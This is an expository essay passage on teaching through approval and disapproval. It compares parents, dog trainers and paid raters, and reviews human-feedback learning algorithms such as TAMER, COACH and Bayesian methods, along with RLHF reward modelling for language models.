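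Castro and colleagues' best argument is that imitation can only rarely and indirectly teach people what not to do. A child can learn to dig up a root by copying its mother, but watching her leave a mushroom alone doesn't show the child that it should avoid the mushroom, because she is leaving thousands of other things alone at the same time.

They are right about imitation, but animals have other ways to learn from one another what to avoid. A young monkey learns to fear snakes by watching an older one panic, and Heyes's rats pushed a joystick less after seeing another rat's pushes fail. In both cases, the learner had to see the other animal panic or fail. A parent can teach a child to avoid a mushroom by scolding, without the child seeing anyone get sick, even if nobody in the family has eaten one for fifty years.

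Castro and colleagues list several other benefits. A parent who disapproves of a clumsy imitation makes the child try again, which keeps skills from degrading. Disapproval also stops children from attempting things they are too young for, and approval can keep up a habit whose benefits the child cannot yet see. They weigh these benefits against the parent's time and energy, although a parent who is already watching a child can correct several habits at once.

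This account fits Hoppitt and Laland's strict definition of social transmission well. The father has acquired the habit of avoiding the mushroom, and his scolding can count as the "associated behaviour" that their definition allows. He therefore transmits a habit to his daughter, whereas a dog trainer who rewards sitting has no such habit to pass on, even if the daughter and the dog both learn by operant conditioning.

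Castro and colleagues believe that no other animal passes on its judgement of a learned behaviour. They cite the primatologists Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney, who watched young vervet monkeys make many mistakes with alarm calls and never saw an adult encourage the right calls or correct the wrong ones. Cowbirds may be an exception. If females learn from one another which songs to prefer, as West suspects, a female who flicks her wing at a male's song is passing on a learned judgement of it, whether or not she means to.

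### What approval adds in a simulation

Castro, Castro-Nogueira and Toro (2024), in *Teaching and the origin of the normativity*, tested the idea with a simulated population of 100 individuals. All of them can imitate behaviours, invent new ones and drop those that don't seem beneficial, but only the assessors approve or disapprove of what their children do. Each individual lives for about 50 rounds on average and spends the first five as a child. It can acquire four behaviours, which differ in how easily a learner can judge them.

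| Behaviour | True effect | What a learner finds out alone | What an assessor parent adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Helpful | It is clearly rewarding, so the learner keeps it | More accurate copying |
| B | Harmful | It is clearly unpleasant, so the learner drops it after five rounds of use | Disapproval, which spares the child those five rounds |
| C | Helpful | The learner notices the benefit with probability 0.2 and otherwise drops it | Approval, which raises the probability to 1 |
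| D | Harmful | The learner notices the harm with probability 0.2 but drops it either way | Disapproval, if the parent noticed the harm |

Approval makes the greatest difference to C. Suppose children can learn C only from a parent who has kept it. Without approval, the chance that C lasts through five more generations is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. With approval, each child of a parent who values C is certain to keep it, so it lasts indefinitely. The difference is smaller in the full simulation, because individuals also copy their peers and can invent behaviours for themselves.

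Approval also improves copying. Behaviours can increase in complexity up to level five. Without an assessor parent, a child correctly copies a behaviour of complexity *i* with probability 1 − 0.05*i*, which is 0.75 at level five. An assessor's child copies its parent perfectly. Castro and colleagues report that assessors have an advantage, and that guidance about which behaviours to keep accounts for an important part of it, beyond the effect of better copying.

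These assumptions favour approval. Children always accept their parents' judgement, and parents are never wrong, because any individual that forms an opinion of a behaviour forms the correct one. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that real parents also approve of useless things, such as wearing earrings. The simulation therefore supports the conclusion that approval is useful only if parents are usually right and children usually accept their judgement.

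Imitation and approval occur together in this simulation, so it is hard to tell how much approval could transmit by itself. In *Cultural transmission and the capacity to approve or disapprove of offspring's behaviour* (2002), Castro and Toro had separated them by including an "only-assessor", an individual that learns by trial and error and can approve or disapprove of its offspring's behaviour but cannot imitate. Its offspring, like the dog in the kitchen, must come up with each action themselves and then see how somebody reacts. Unlike the dog, they may end up behaving like the individual who reacted. Castro and Toro argue that human culture needed both imitation and approval or disapproval.

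### A scolding costs less than a poisoning

Cadenas reaches a similar conclusion by considering the risk and effort of learning. In Boyd and Richerson's models, finding things out for oneself is reliable but risky or laborious, and natural selection favours learning from others where that is safer or easier. They counted reinforcement among the risky or laborious ways to learn. Cadenas replies that the risk and effort depend on where the reinforcement comes from. A scolding can teach a child that a mushroom is poisonous and do no more than upset the child, whereas learning this by eating the mushroom could be fatal.

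Approval or disapproval also comes promptly. When a crop fails months after sowing, the farmer cannot easily tell whether to blame her technique, the seed, the soil or the weather. Someone who knows farming can frown at her technique while she is still using it. Cadenas adds the example of a farmer's child who has to plant a whole field with corn kernels at set distances and will soon start dropping kernels and taking shortcuts unless a disapproving adult is nearby.

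Scolding can safely teach a child not to eat a poisonous mushroom only because someone once ate one, or watched someone else eat it. Parental approval is therefore a poor way to discover which mushrooms are poisonous but a very good way to share the discovery, which theorists of culture call transmission.

To learn from approval, a child must be able to trust the person who gives it. Cadenas asks how a learner scolded by a farmer for poor technique can know that the farmer wants to teach them and not to deceive them. He answers that their interests must be at least partly aligned. If the farmer is the learner's father, he has no reason to teach bad farming.

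Interests are less likely to coincide outside the family. Yet *Cultural transmission and social control of human behavior* (2010), another paper by Castro's group, emphasizes that people also judge the behaviour of those they aren't related to. Here Cadenas relies on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues that our ancestors were already cooperating 1.8 million years ago, for example by hunting in groups. Everyone who took part in a hunt was there when the meat was divided, so they could all see who took too much and had a reason to object. Parents who approved when their children shared fairly therefore helped both the children and the other hunters. This account of a very distant past is plausible, and Cadenas claims only that norms *could* have begun this way.

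Aligned interests matter less when a person trains a dog with biscuits. A parent who frowns at a mushroom is warning the child about a poisoning that would happen whether or not anybody frowned, so the warning can be mistaken or dishonest. A biscuit for sitting is a sign only of further biscuits, so the person's reasons for giving it matter little.

Much human approval falls between the mushroom and biscuit cases. The Kantu of Kalimantan, in Borneo, choose where to sow by watching birds. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has suggested that this helps them by making the choice effectively random, since people choosing for themselves tend to plant where it has just flooded, mistakenly believing that a second flood is unlikely. Cadenas proposes that approval helps to keep such customs going. A bad harvest seldom discredits the practice, because somebody may have performed the ritual wrongly,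 but neighbours react at once to anyone who ignores the omens.

If both are right, the neighbours pass on a useful practice without knowing why it is useful. By the content criterion, they have supplied information about what to do but not about why it is worth doing. Cadenas concedes that only formal models and experiments can establish whether approval is strong enough to sustain divination.

### Why children care about approval

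A child can learn to avoid a poisonous food from a scolding instead of from being poisoned, but only if the child minds being scolded. Castro and colleagues think that humans evolved to be receptive to their parents' approval and disapproval, and they quote the economist Herbert Simon, who called this tendency "docility". Cadenas thinks that children could acquire it by ordinary learning. A contented parent tends to bring food, warmth and gentle touch, and an angry one brings loud noises, so the child comes to value the parent's good mood for its own sake, just as an animal comes to value a trainer's click that has been paired with food.

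Chimpanzees raised in human homes got food, warmth and scoldings from their human parents. According to the reports that Castro and colleagues cite, they became somewhat socialized but stayed much wilder than children. If pairing approval with comfort were enough to socialize a chimpanzee, they should have become more obedient than that. A chimpanzee differs from a child in many other ways, and the reports are informal, but they suggest that children start with some advantage.

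When a father frowns at something his daughter does, she does it less. Her learning is operant conditioning whether evolution or experience made his frown unpleasant to her.

What the child learns from her father's disapproval is less certain. She may learn that the mushroom is bad, or only that he gets angry when she touches it. If she learns that it is bad, she will avoid it even when he is away. Otherwise, she may not. In Castro and colleagues' simulation, a child stops a behaviour for good after meeting with disapproval, which amounts to assuming that she learns the behaviour is bad. The psychologists who argued over Greenspoon's murmurs had to decide, similarly, whether the murmurs were a reward that strengthened a response or a clue to what somebody else had in mind.

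### Parents, dog handlers and paid raters as teachers

Boyd and Richerson's own definition of culture leaves a way to settle the disagreement, because it includes whatever people acquire from one another by teaching. If a parent who scolds a child is teaching it, the scolding transmits culture by their definition, even though their models treat reinforcement as individual learning. In a later version of the definition, they also added "other forms of social transmission". (Neither version covers a dog that learns from a person, since the two are not of the same species.)

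Caro and Hauser's definition counts encouragement and punishment as ways to teach, and Kline lists evaluative feedback as one of five types of teaching. The other four are tolerating a learner nearby, giving it opportunities to practise, drawing its attention to a place or object, and instructing it directly. Castro and colleagues also use the term "evaluative feedback" for what assessor parents do.

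But encouragement and punishment alone are not enough, because Caro and Hauser set other conditions. The table applies these conditions to a parent, a dog handler and a person paid to rate a language model's answers. Engineers use such ratings to work out the reward that trains the model.

| Caro and Hauser's condition | Parent | Dog handler | Paid rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor changes its behaviour only in the presence of a naive pupil | Mostly | Yes | Doubtful |
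| The tutor bears a cost, or at least gains no immediate benefit | Yes, unless the parent just wants some peace | Yes, if a fee doesn't count | Yes, if wages don't count |
| The tutor encourages or punishes the pupil's behaviour, gives it experience or sets an example | Yes | Yes | Yes, but indirectly |
| The pupil learns something sooner or better than it otherwise would, or learns something it otherwise would not | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the training works |

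Parents meet the first condition reasonably well, since they scold a toddler for reaching towards a fire but not another adult who is tending it. It is harder to see the rater as adjusting to a pupil. The model need not be running when the rater reads its answers. The rater does the same work whether the model is early in training or already very good, and would do the same work if the company used the ratings only to measure the model.

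The condition about cost applies well to parents. When a father scolds his daughter over a mushroom, he makes some effort and gains nothing at that moment. When he tells her to stop shouting because he has a headache, he benefits as soon as she stops, so by this definition he isn't teaching her, although she may learn to be quieter. Castro and colleagues make the same distinction between humans and chimpanzees. In their view, a chimpanzee objects to what others do only when their behavior directly affects it.

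Wages make this condition harder to apply, because paid raters, dog handlers who charge by the hour and schoolteachers all benefit almost immediately. A definition of teaching that excluded schoolteachers would be no use for humans. The sensible solution is to count only benefits that come from the pupil's behaviour itself, such as the father's peace and quiet. The rater then meets the condition, since someone with no tax question, for example, gains nothing from a good answer about tax law.

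The solution has a drawback, though. Biologists want the condition because an animal that gives something up for no immediate return is probably doing so for the sake of what the pupil will learn. A rater's work is explained by the wage. If anyone is spending money now for the sake of what the model will learn, it is the company. One could therefore call the company the teacher and the rater part of its method, much as the owner of a treat dispenser uses the machine to teach a dog to lie on a rug.

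Kline defines teaching as behaviour that evolved to help others learn. A parent's approval counts as teaching under this definition if Castro and colleagues are right about its evolutionary history. Clickers and rating screens are recent inventions, so handlers and raters who use them are teaching only if they are applying an old human habit of approving and disapproving in a new setting. This is easy to believe of a handler who is pleased with a dog, but less obvious for a rater comparing two paragraphs about tax law.

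### Teaching as a class of its own

Caro and Hauser regarded teaching as a form of social learning, so for them a child who learns from a scolding learns socially. Heyes's strict definition of 2012 instead puts teaching and communication in a third class, neither social nor asocial. The daughter's learning about the mushroom belongs in that class because her father means her to learn about it.

Heyes's boundary depends on why the other individual acted, not on what the learner learns or how, so it can separate cases that look alike. If a mother jumps back from a snake because it startled her, and her child becomes afraid of snakes, the child has learned socially. If she had already seen the snake and jumps back on purpose so that the child will take notice, she has taught the child, though the child may learn exactly the same thing in exactly the same way.

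The father and the dog handler both fall into the third class, because both intend to inform the learner. The paid rater also gives judgements deliberately, but those judgements are meant for the company that asked for them. Heyes's exclusion applies to behaviour meant to inform the *observer*, and the rater may not think about what the model will learn.

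## Artificial agents trained by a person who watches and gives reward

A paid rater may never see the language model that learns from the ratings. In some other systems, a person watches an artificial learner and rewards it as it acts, as a dog trainer does. Psychologists could argue for years over whether Greenspoon's murmur was a reward or a message, but a programmer who builds such a learner has to choose how to treat the person's signals, because the learner needs an exact rule for what to do with each signal.

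### What people do when they train a virtual dog

The psychologist Mark Ho and colleagues studied what kind of learner people have in mind when they give rewards. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) questioned the common assumption in psychology that reward and punishment from other people work through the same learning mechanisms as any other good or bad outcome. They had already begun to test how people teach.

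In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) had 39 people train virtual dogs on a grid of nine squares. The dog's house was in the top right corner. A path led to it from the bottom left corner, up the left side and along the top, and the other four squares were garden. After each step, the person moved a slider to any point between a mild electric shock (−1) and a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. Each person judged all 24 possible steps, and a different dog took each one.

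Suppose the dog is on a simpler path, three steps from the house, and gets +1 for each step forward, nothing for a step back, and no more rewards once it is inside. A dog that walks straight in earns 3, while one that keeps stepping forward and back earns 1 every two steps without end and has 4 by the seventh step. Even if the dog knew that the session would stop after nine steps, it would earn the most, 6, by stepping back three times on the way in.

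Ho and his colleagues call this a *positive reward cycle*. The trainer can remove it by rewarding only the arrival, or by subtracting 1 for each step back. But a dog that takes +1 to mean "that was the right step" has no reason to repeat the loop. After three rewards it knows the right step at each point on the path, and it goes in.

People's rewards don't suit a learner that maximises reward if a loop back to the start earns a positive total. On the nine-square grid, Ho and colleagues added up the rewards each person gave for a six-step loop that followed the path, cut through the garden and returned to the start. The average total was +1.20, and it was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Only one person's rewards were of the kind a maximiser needs. Seventeen people rewarded right steps and punished wrong ones. Another 17 rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house, a pattern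 neither hypothesis had predicted.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports further experiments. In one, half of the people used a scale from a shock to a biscuit, and the other half used a scale from a harsh scolding to strong praise. Loops appeared for 36 of the 40 people using the first scale and 35 of the 40 using the second, so people used shocks and biscuits in much the same way as scolding and praise.

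People might create loops at first and remove them later. To test this, the researchers had 37 people train a single dog that improved over several days regardless of what they did. When it walked the six-step loop on the eighth day, it still received +0.67 on average. Another 41 people saw seven days of perfect behaviour before the loop and gave it +0.19, not clearly different from zero. They had gradually reduced their rewards for steps the dog had mastered, though not to nothing.

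In the last three experiments, with 180 people each, the learners did respond to feedback. Four of the six algorithms maximised reward and two treated it as a signal. Two experiments showed the learner as a dog, and the third showed it as a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet. People got all the learners to stay on the path, but were much less successful at getting the maximisers to finish. People training the maximisers saw them going round in loops, but did not cut rewards any more than people training the other learners did. All six algorithms could learn the task, because a simulated teacher eventually taught them by rewarding only the arrival and punishing mistakes.

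Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward to communicate. The loops alone are weak evidence for this, since the researchers note that people who understand reward-maximising algorithms often create loops by mistake. The fact that people kept the loops after seeing their effect is stronger evidence, although some may not have known how to stop them. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* supports the conclusion more directly, finding that people expect harmless punishments that convey a message to work as well as harmful ones.

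The experiments also don't show that real dogs understand rewards as messages. The loop is worth more than going into the house only to a learner that gives enough weight to later rewards. Suppose that each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. One step from the house on the simple path, going in is worth 1. Stepping back, forward and then in is worth γ + γ², which is more than 1 only if γ is above about 0.62. A dog that cares mostly about the next reward would therefore go in without understanding any message. However, Ho's participants did not think their dogs were that short-sighted, since 35 of the 39 believed that a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises.

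For someone choosing an algorithm, it matters less why people create loops than that they do.

### Reward to be maximised

The simplest choice is to treat the person's feedback like points in a game. The learner estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action *a* in situation *s*, which includes the rewards it expects later. After each step, a standard version of this method, called Q-learning, updates the estimate:

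Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [f + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here f is the feedback, s′ is the next situation, α is the speed of learning, and "max" picks out the best next action. The rule closely resembles the one Lind and colleagues used to simulate social learning in animals, with a person's feedback in place of the inborn value of food.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes two early systems of this type. One was Cobot, a program that learned from users' reactions in an online chat room. The other worked in a virtual kitchen and added the trainer's reward to the reward from the task itself. Cobot's developers had difficulties because people gave it less feedback over time. An agent that maximises reward can only treat this decline as a drop in the value of its actions, even though the people may just be satisfied.

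On the three-step path, such a learner does learn that each step forward earns 1, which the trainer knew, but not that it should go into the house, which the trainer was trying to teach it. It may also discover a loop in the rewards that the trainer doesn't know about, much as a bird may find food nobody meant it to have. By the content criterion, its learning is therefore only partly social, although every reward came from a person.

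### Predicting the trainer's judgement

Knox and Stone noticed that a trainer's feedback usually takes an action's later effects into account. Someone who sees a piece land badly in Tetris, for example, knows it will cause trouble later and can disapprove at once. The learner therefore doesn't need to add up future rewards. Knox and Stone's system, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns to predict the trainer's feedback and always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

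The prediction is Ĥ(s, a) = w · x, where x is a list of numbers describing the situation and the action, and w is a list of weights. Whenever the trainer gives feedback h, the program corrects the weights in proportion to its error:

w ← w + α [h − w · x] x

This is like the Q-learning rule with γ set to zero. On the three-step path, TAMER learns to predict 1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, so it walks straight into the house. It ignores silence from the trainer, who may have stopped paying attention.

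If the learner acts faster than a person can react, the program divides each piece of feedback among recent steps. Each step's share is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it, and steps less than 0.2 seconds old get none.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and 19 trained it to drive a simulated car out of a valley by rocking back and forth. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task could not program. In its third game of Tetris, TAMER cleared 65.89 lines on average. A program that learned from the game's own score was clearing about 5 lines per game by then and peaked at about 50 after 120 games. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. TAMER thus learned quickly but did not reach a high final score, and most trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve it further.

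TAMER acquires information that the trainer had, because it never received the game's score and could learn which moves were good only from the trainer's approval. A badly placed piece causes trouble in Tetris whether or not anyone disapproves, so TAMER is more like a child who learns about a poisonous mushroom from a frown than a dog who learns that sitting earns a biscuit. However, it does not learn why a move is bad, and it would learn to play badly just as readily if the trainer preferred that.

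### A comment on what the learner does now

A fixed prediction for each action works only if the trainer's standards stay the same. Knox and Stone suspected that these standards rise as the learner improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with another virtual dog. People watched it make two trips to a goal by a bad route through forbidden squares, a middling route that avoided them, or the best and shortest route. On the third trip, the dog always took the middling route.

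On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of that trip an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had always taken the middling route, and −10.8 if it had been good. People therefore praised or scolded the same step depending on what the dog usually did, which TAMER's formula does not account for.

The researchers proposed that such feedback resembles what mathematicians call the *advantage* of an action:

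A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average value of what the learner currently does in that situation. Suppose the bad route is worth 2, the middling route 6 and the best route 10. The middling route has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4 for a dog that always takes the bad route, so it deserves praise, but an advantage of 6 − 10 = −4 for a dog that always takes the best route. The best route also earns less praise as the dog takes it more often. A dog that takes it half the time, and the bad route otherwise, should get 4 for it, but a dog that takes it nine times in ten should get only 0.8. Ho's participants had reduced their rewards in a similar way.

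Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), applies the feedback directly to the learner's *policy*, the part that gives each action a probability π(s, a):

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in them that raises the action's probability fastest. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for frequent actions getting feedback more often. Approval raises an action's probability, disapproval lowers it, and silence leaves it unchanged. On the three-step path, each +1 makes stepping forward more likely, so this learner also finishes the path.

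MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train a small wheeled robot that chose a movement about 30 times a second. The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. For one of them, the trainer taught it to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and rewarded it there. The robot learned the three simpler behaviours with TAMER, but not the two that combined several parts.

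TAMER also lost a behaviour because of a reward. The trainer had given the robot many quick rewards for staying still, but when the trainer later gave it a single reward for staying still, it moved off. The single reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so the program lowered its prediction for staying still until it fell below the one for moving forward. COACH avoids this problem because any reward strengthens the action. However, the only trainer in the robot comparison was a co-author of the paper, who knew how to use COACH well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to learning from raw images in the game Minecraft.

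It is less clear whether COACH acquires information from the trainer. It stores no prediction of the trainer's opinions, and training changes only its own tendencies to act. If the content criterion requires a learner to store information in a form it could use for other purposes, COACH doesn't meet it. But Galef's rats show that they have learned what their companions ate only by choosing the same food, and researchers count that as acquiring information. By that standard COACH meets the criterion, because the trainer's judgement of which actions are improvements comes to guide its behaviour.

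COACH also fits the psychologists' definition of reinforcement better than the title of Ho's 2019 paper might suggest, because approval makes an action more likely to recur. The experiments with virtual dogs are evidence against treating people's feedback as a quantity to add up over time, but not against operant conditioning in general.

### Evidence about what the trainer has in mind

The remaining approach is to work out what the trainer wants, treating each response as a clue. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, assume that the trainer has a target behaviour in mind and misjudges an action with probability ε. The trainer stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action that seems right, and with probability μ₋ after one that seems wrong. The chance of each response is then:

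| Trainer's response | If the action was right | If the action was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

The learner uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence. It multiplies the probability of each possible target by the chance that a trainer with that target would have responded this way, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

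Silence can therefore be informative. Suppose there are four actions, each equally likely to be the right one, and the trainer misjudges one action in ten. If the trainer usually rewards right actions and says nothing about wrong ones (μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9), silence lowers the probability that the action was right from 25 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the trainer instead usually punishes wrong actions and says nothing about right ones, silence raises it to about 60 per cent.

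Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, found that the trainer responded mainly to right actions in 125 of 227 training sessions, a habit they compare to clicker training. The trainer usually responded to both right and wrong actions in 93 sessions, mainly to wrong ones in six, and rarely to either in three.

In the 2014 study by Loftin and colleagues, people trained a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. The rats came from 12 places, and the dog could run in four directions. With the Bayesian algorithm, the dog learned fully correct behaviour in 53 per cent of sessions. With two algorithms that treated feedback as numbers, modelled on TAMER and Cobot, it did so in 17 and 19 per cent.

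Loops cannot explain this difference, because each rat required only one move. Silence cannot explain it either, because this version of the Bayesian algorithm assumed that trainers were equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong actions. Counting only the last response to each move may have helped the algorithm, because it let trainers correct a slip, whereas the other two added up all the responses. A second version also estimated each trainer's habits from their earlier responses. In a later study, it reached a fully correct behaviour in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for the first version. Many people dropped out of the first study, however, and only 71 of the 126 participants finished training even one learner.

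The Bayesian learner meets the content criterion most clearly, because it calculates the probability that the trainer wants each behaviour. The two learners in Ho's experiments that treated feedback as a signal worked the same way, and one of them began with 2,592 possible target behaviours on the nine-square grid. Calculating these probabilities doesn't make their learning mechanism specifically social, because the same formulas could describe a treat dispenser with a faulty sensor, which sometimes rewards the wrong posture and sometimes fails to respond.

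### Live human feedback in 2025 and 2026

TAMER and COACH are now mainly reference points for newer systems. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the main theoretical contribution of such work as recognizing that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. It classes TAMER as replacing the task's reward and COACH as guiding the learner's updates.

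Engineers still use live feedback as reward. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes an earlier system, GUIDE, that used this feedback directly and performed better than other methods on difficult visual tasks. GUIDE also trained a program to predict the person's ratings, so that the agent could keep learning after the person left. Its success depended heavily on who gave the ratings, and people who did better on certain cognitive tests trained better agents.

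Pref-GUIDE handles changing standards differently from COACH. It compares ratings that a person gave within a short period and keeps only which behaviour they preferred. The person's standards have little time to change between ratings, so the comparison should hold even if the same behaviour would have earned a different number an hour earlier. *CueLearner* (2025) also learns from relative feedback, and notes that people find comparisons easier than absolute judgements. But the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) considers asking people to choose between two performances more practical in simulation than with real robots.

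In *Res-HIL* (2026), the person doesn't rate anything but takes control of the robot when it is about to go wrong. The program then subtracts a penalty from the rewards for the last few steps before the takeover:

new reward for the step *i* places before the last one = old reward − λρⁱ

If λ is 0.4 and ρ is 0.5, for example, the last step loses 0.4, the one before it 0.2 and the one before that 0.1. The penalties shrink because earlier steps are less likely to have caused the problem. Because the robot still learns to maximise the resulting reward, the developers limit the total penalty so that frequent takeovers don't outweigh the reward for completing the task. A person who steps in to help therefore also punishes the robot, perhaps without thinking of it as punishment.

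*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) separates the person from the learner. In a session of about an hour, people rated recorded clips, at most 200 steps long, of simulated robots. The researchers used each person's ratings to train a program that gives rewards, then trained a new agent with it. Nobody watched this agent learn, so nobody could raise their standards as it improved or step in if it found a loop.

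## Language models trained on raters' comparisons

Companies that train language models also separate the human judges from the system being trained. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and writes an answer by choosing one piece at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a second network learns to predict their choices. Engineers then use those predictions to reward the model.

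### How the method works

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train systems on tasks that people can judge but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. A person watched two one- or two-second clips of the robot and chose the better one. A network called the reward predictor learned to predict these choices. Meanwhile, the policy, the network that controlled the robot, tried out movements and learned to make the ones that had a high predicted reward.

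The robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as rewarding the policy with the true score. Results on Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the policy did, whereas TAMER needed a trainer to watch it play.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the method to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 users' requests, known as prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked between four and nine answers, most of which the newly trained model had written. One ranking can supply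 up to 36 pairwise comparisons. A reward model learned to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score.

In the last stage, the policy started as a copy of the model that had imitated the contractors, and wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each answer, with no ranking by contractors, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Contractors later preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

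The reward model's scores have to fit people's choices. Both teams used the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores of two answers, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability that the rater prefers A is 50 per cent. If A's score is higher by 2, it is about 88 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it. A comparison therefore shows which answer is better, but not whether either is good. A rater who ranks nine bad answers still has to put one of them first, whereas a dog trainer can withhold the biscuit from every attempt.

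The policy then learns to maximise

average r(y) − β × average log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where y is an answer that the policy writes, π(y) is the probability that the policy gives it, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The second average, called the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model, and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting. Engineers include the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people have compared.

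In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, and the policy later moved beyond what those comparisons covered. A policy playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. Ho's virtual dogs had gone round in loops because of the rewards people gave them, but nobody had rewarded the endless rally, which resulted from a faulty prediction of reward.

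Since InstructGPT, developers have begun to get much of their feedback from AI systems instead of people, according to Lambert (2026) in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. They have also shifted computing power towards tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. Lambert reports that developers still use people's preferences, but that these are no longer the industry's main concern.

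### Two learners

Saying that a language model "learns from human feedback" conflates two learners, the reward model and the language model itself, which learn in very different ways. The reward model receives pairs of answers and a record of which answer in each pair someone preferred. It tries nothing out and receives no reward. It is a little like a young female cowbird watching other females' wing strokes.

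The policy is more like the male. It produces an answer, gets a score and becomes more or less likely to produce similar answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, describes this as learning from one's own graded attempts instead of from someone else's examples.

The reward model is a social learner by the influence criterion, because people's choices determine what it learns. It also does well on the content criterion. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the rankings of four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices made by those four groups and 69.6 per cent of those made by the group left out. The contractors agreed with one another only 72.6 per cent of the time. Hoppitt and Laland's narrower concept of social transmission also fits, at least if a network can count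 as an individual, because the reward model acquired a preference that the raters had and expressed.

However, the model doesn't always acquire a preference that the raters had. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example in which people notice some differences between answers more easily than others. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and 88 per cent prefer B to C, perhaps because C's flaw is easy to spot beside B. A majority prefers A to each of the others, yet the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these choices put B above A, because B's large win over C raises its score. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

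It is less certain whether raters meet the inadvertence criterion. They convey their judgements deliberately, but Heyes's strict definition depends on whom the judgements are meant for. A rater thinking only of the company could meet it, but one who sees the job as teaching an AI could not.

The reward model is not a social learner by the mechanism criterion, because much the same method could learn from the results of chess matches. Christiano and colleagues point out that the formula relating the model's scores to people's choices resembles the Elo system for rating chess players.

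The policy fails the mechanism criterion too. In some of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human raters with a program that compared clips by their true score, and they didn't have to change the policy's learning algorithm. The inadvertence criterion is awkward to apply, because the reward model has no intentions and the raters addressed their judgements to someone other than the policy. Only the engineers might intend the scores to inform the policy.

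Whether the policy meets the other two criteria depends on what it gets from the raters, with whom it usually has no direct contact. OpenAI's contractors were mostly judging the policy's predecessor, because most of the answers they ranked came from models that had only imitated demonstrations, and a smaller number came from policies already trained on reward. Strictly speaking, the policy's reward depends on a prediction of how a person would judge its answer, rather than on an actual judgement of it, and that prediction is based on how people judged other answers.

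### Whether a reward model is like a scent mark

Heyes's 1994 definition of social learning also covers learning from another animal's products, such as a scent mark that remains after the animal has gone. The contractors' rankings are products in this sense, but the policy receives only scores from a network that engineers built and trained on those rankings.

The reward model can be called the raters' product even though engineers built it. Hoppitt and Laland count a chef's written recipe as a means of social transmission, and the recipe would still be the chef's if a printer had set it in type. The engineers do contribute more than a printer. For example, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritize helpfulness when ranking answers for training. This makes the reward model partly the engineers' product, but it is still a product of people.

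A better objection is that a reward model scores answers that nobody has ranked. A scent mark is left by something an animal did, whereas a reward model's score predicts what people would do. Still, these predictions carry information about the raters, as the figures for predicting their choices show. By contrast, a baited food well, which nobody in the field counts as a social influence, gives a bird almost no information about the experimenter's preferences.

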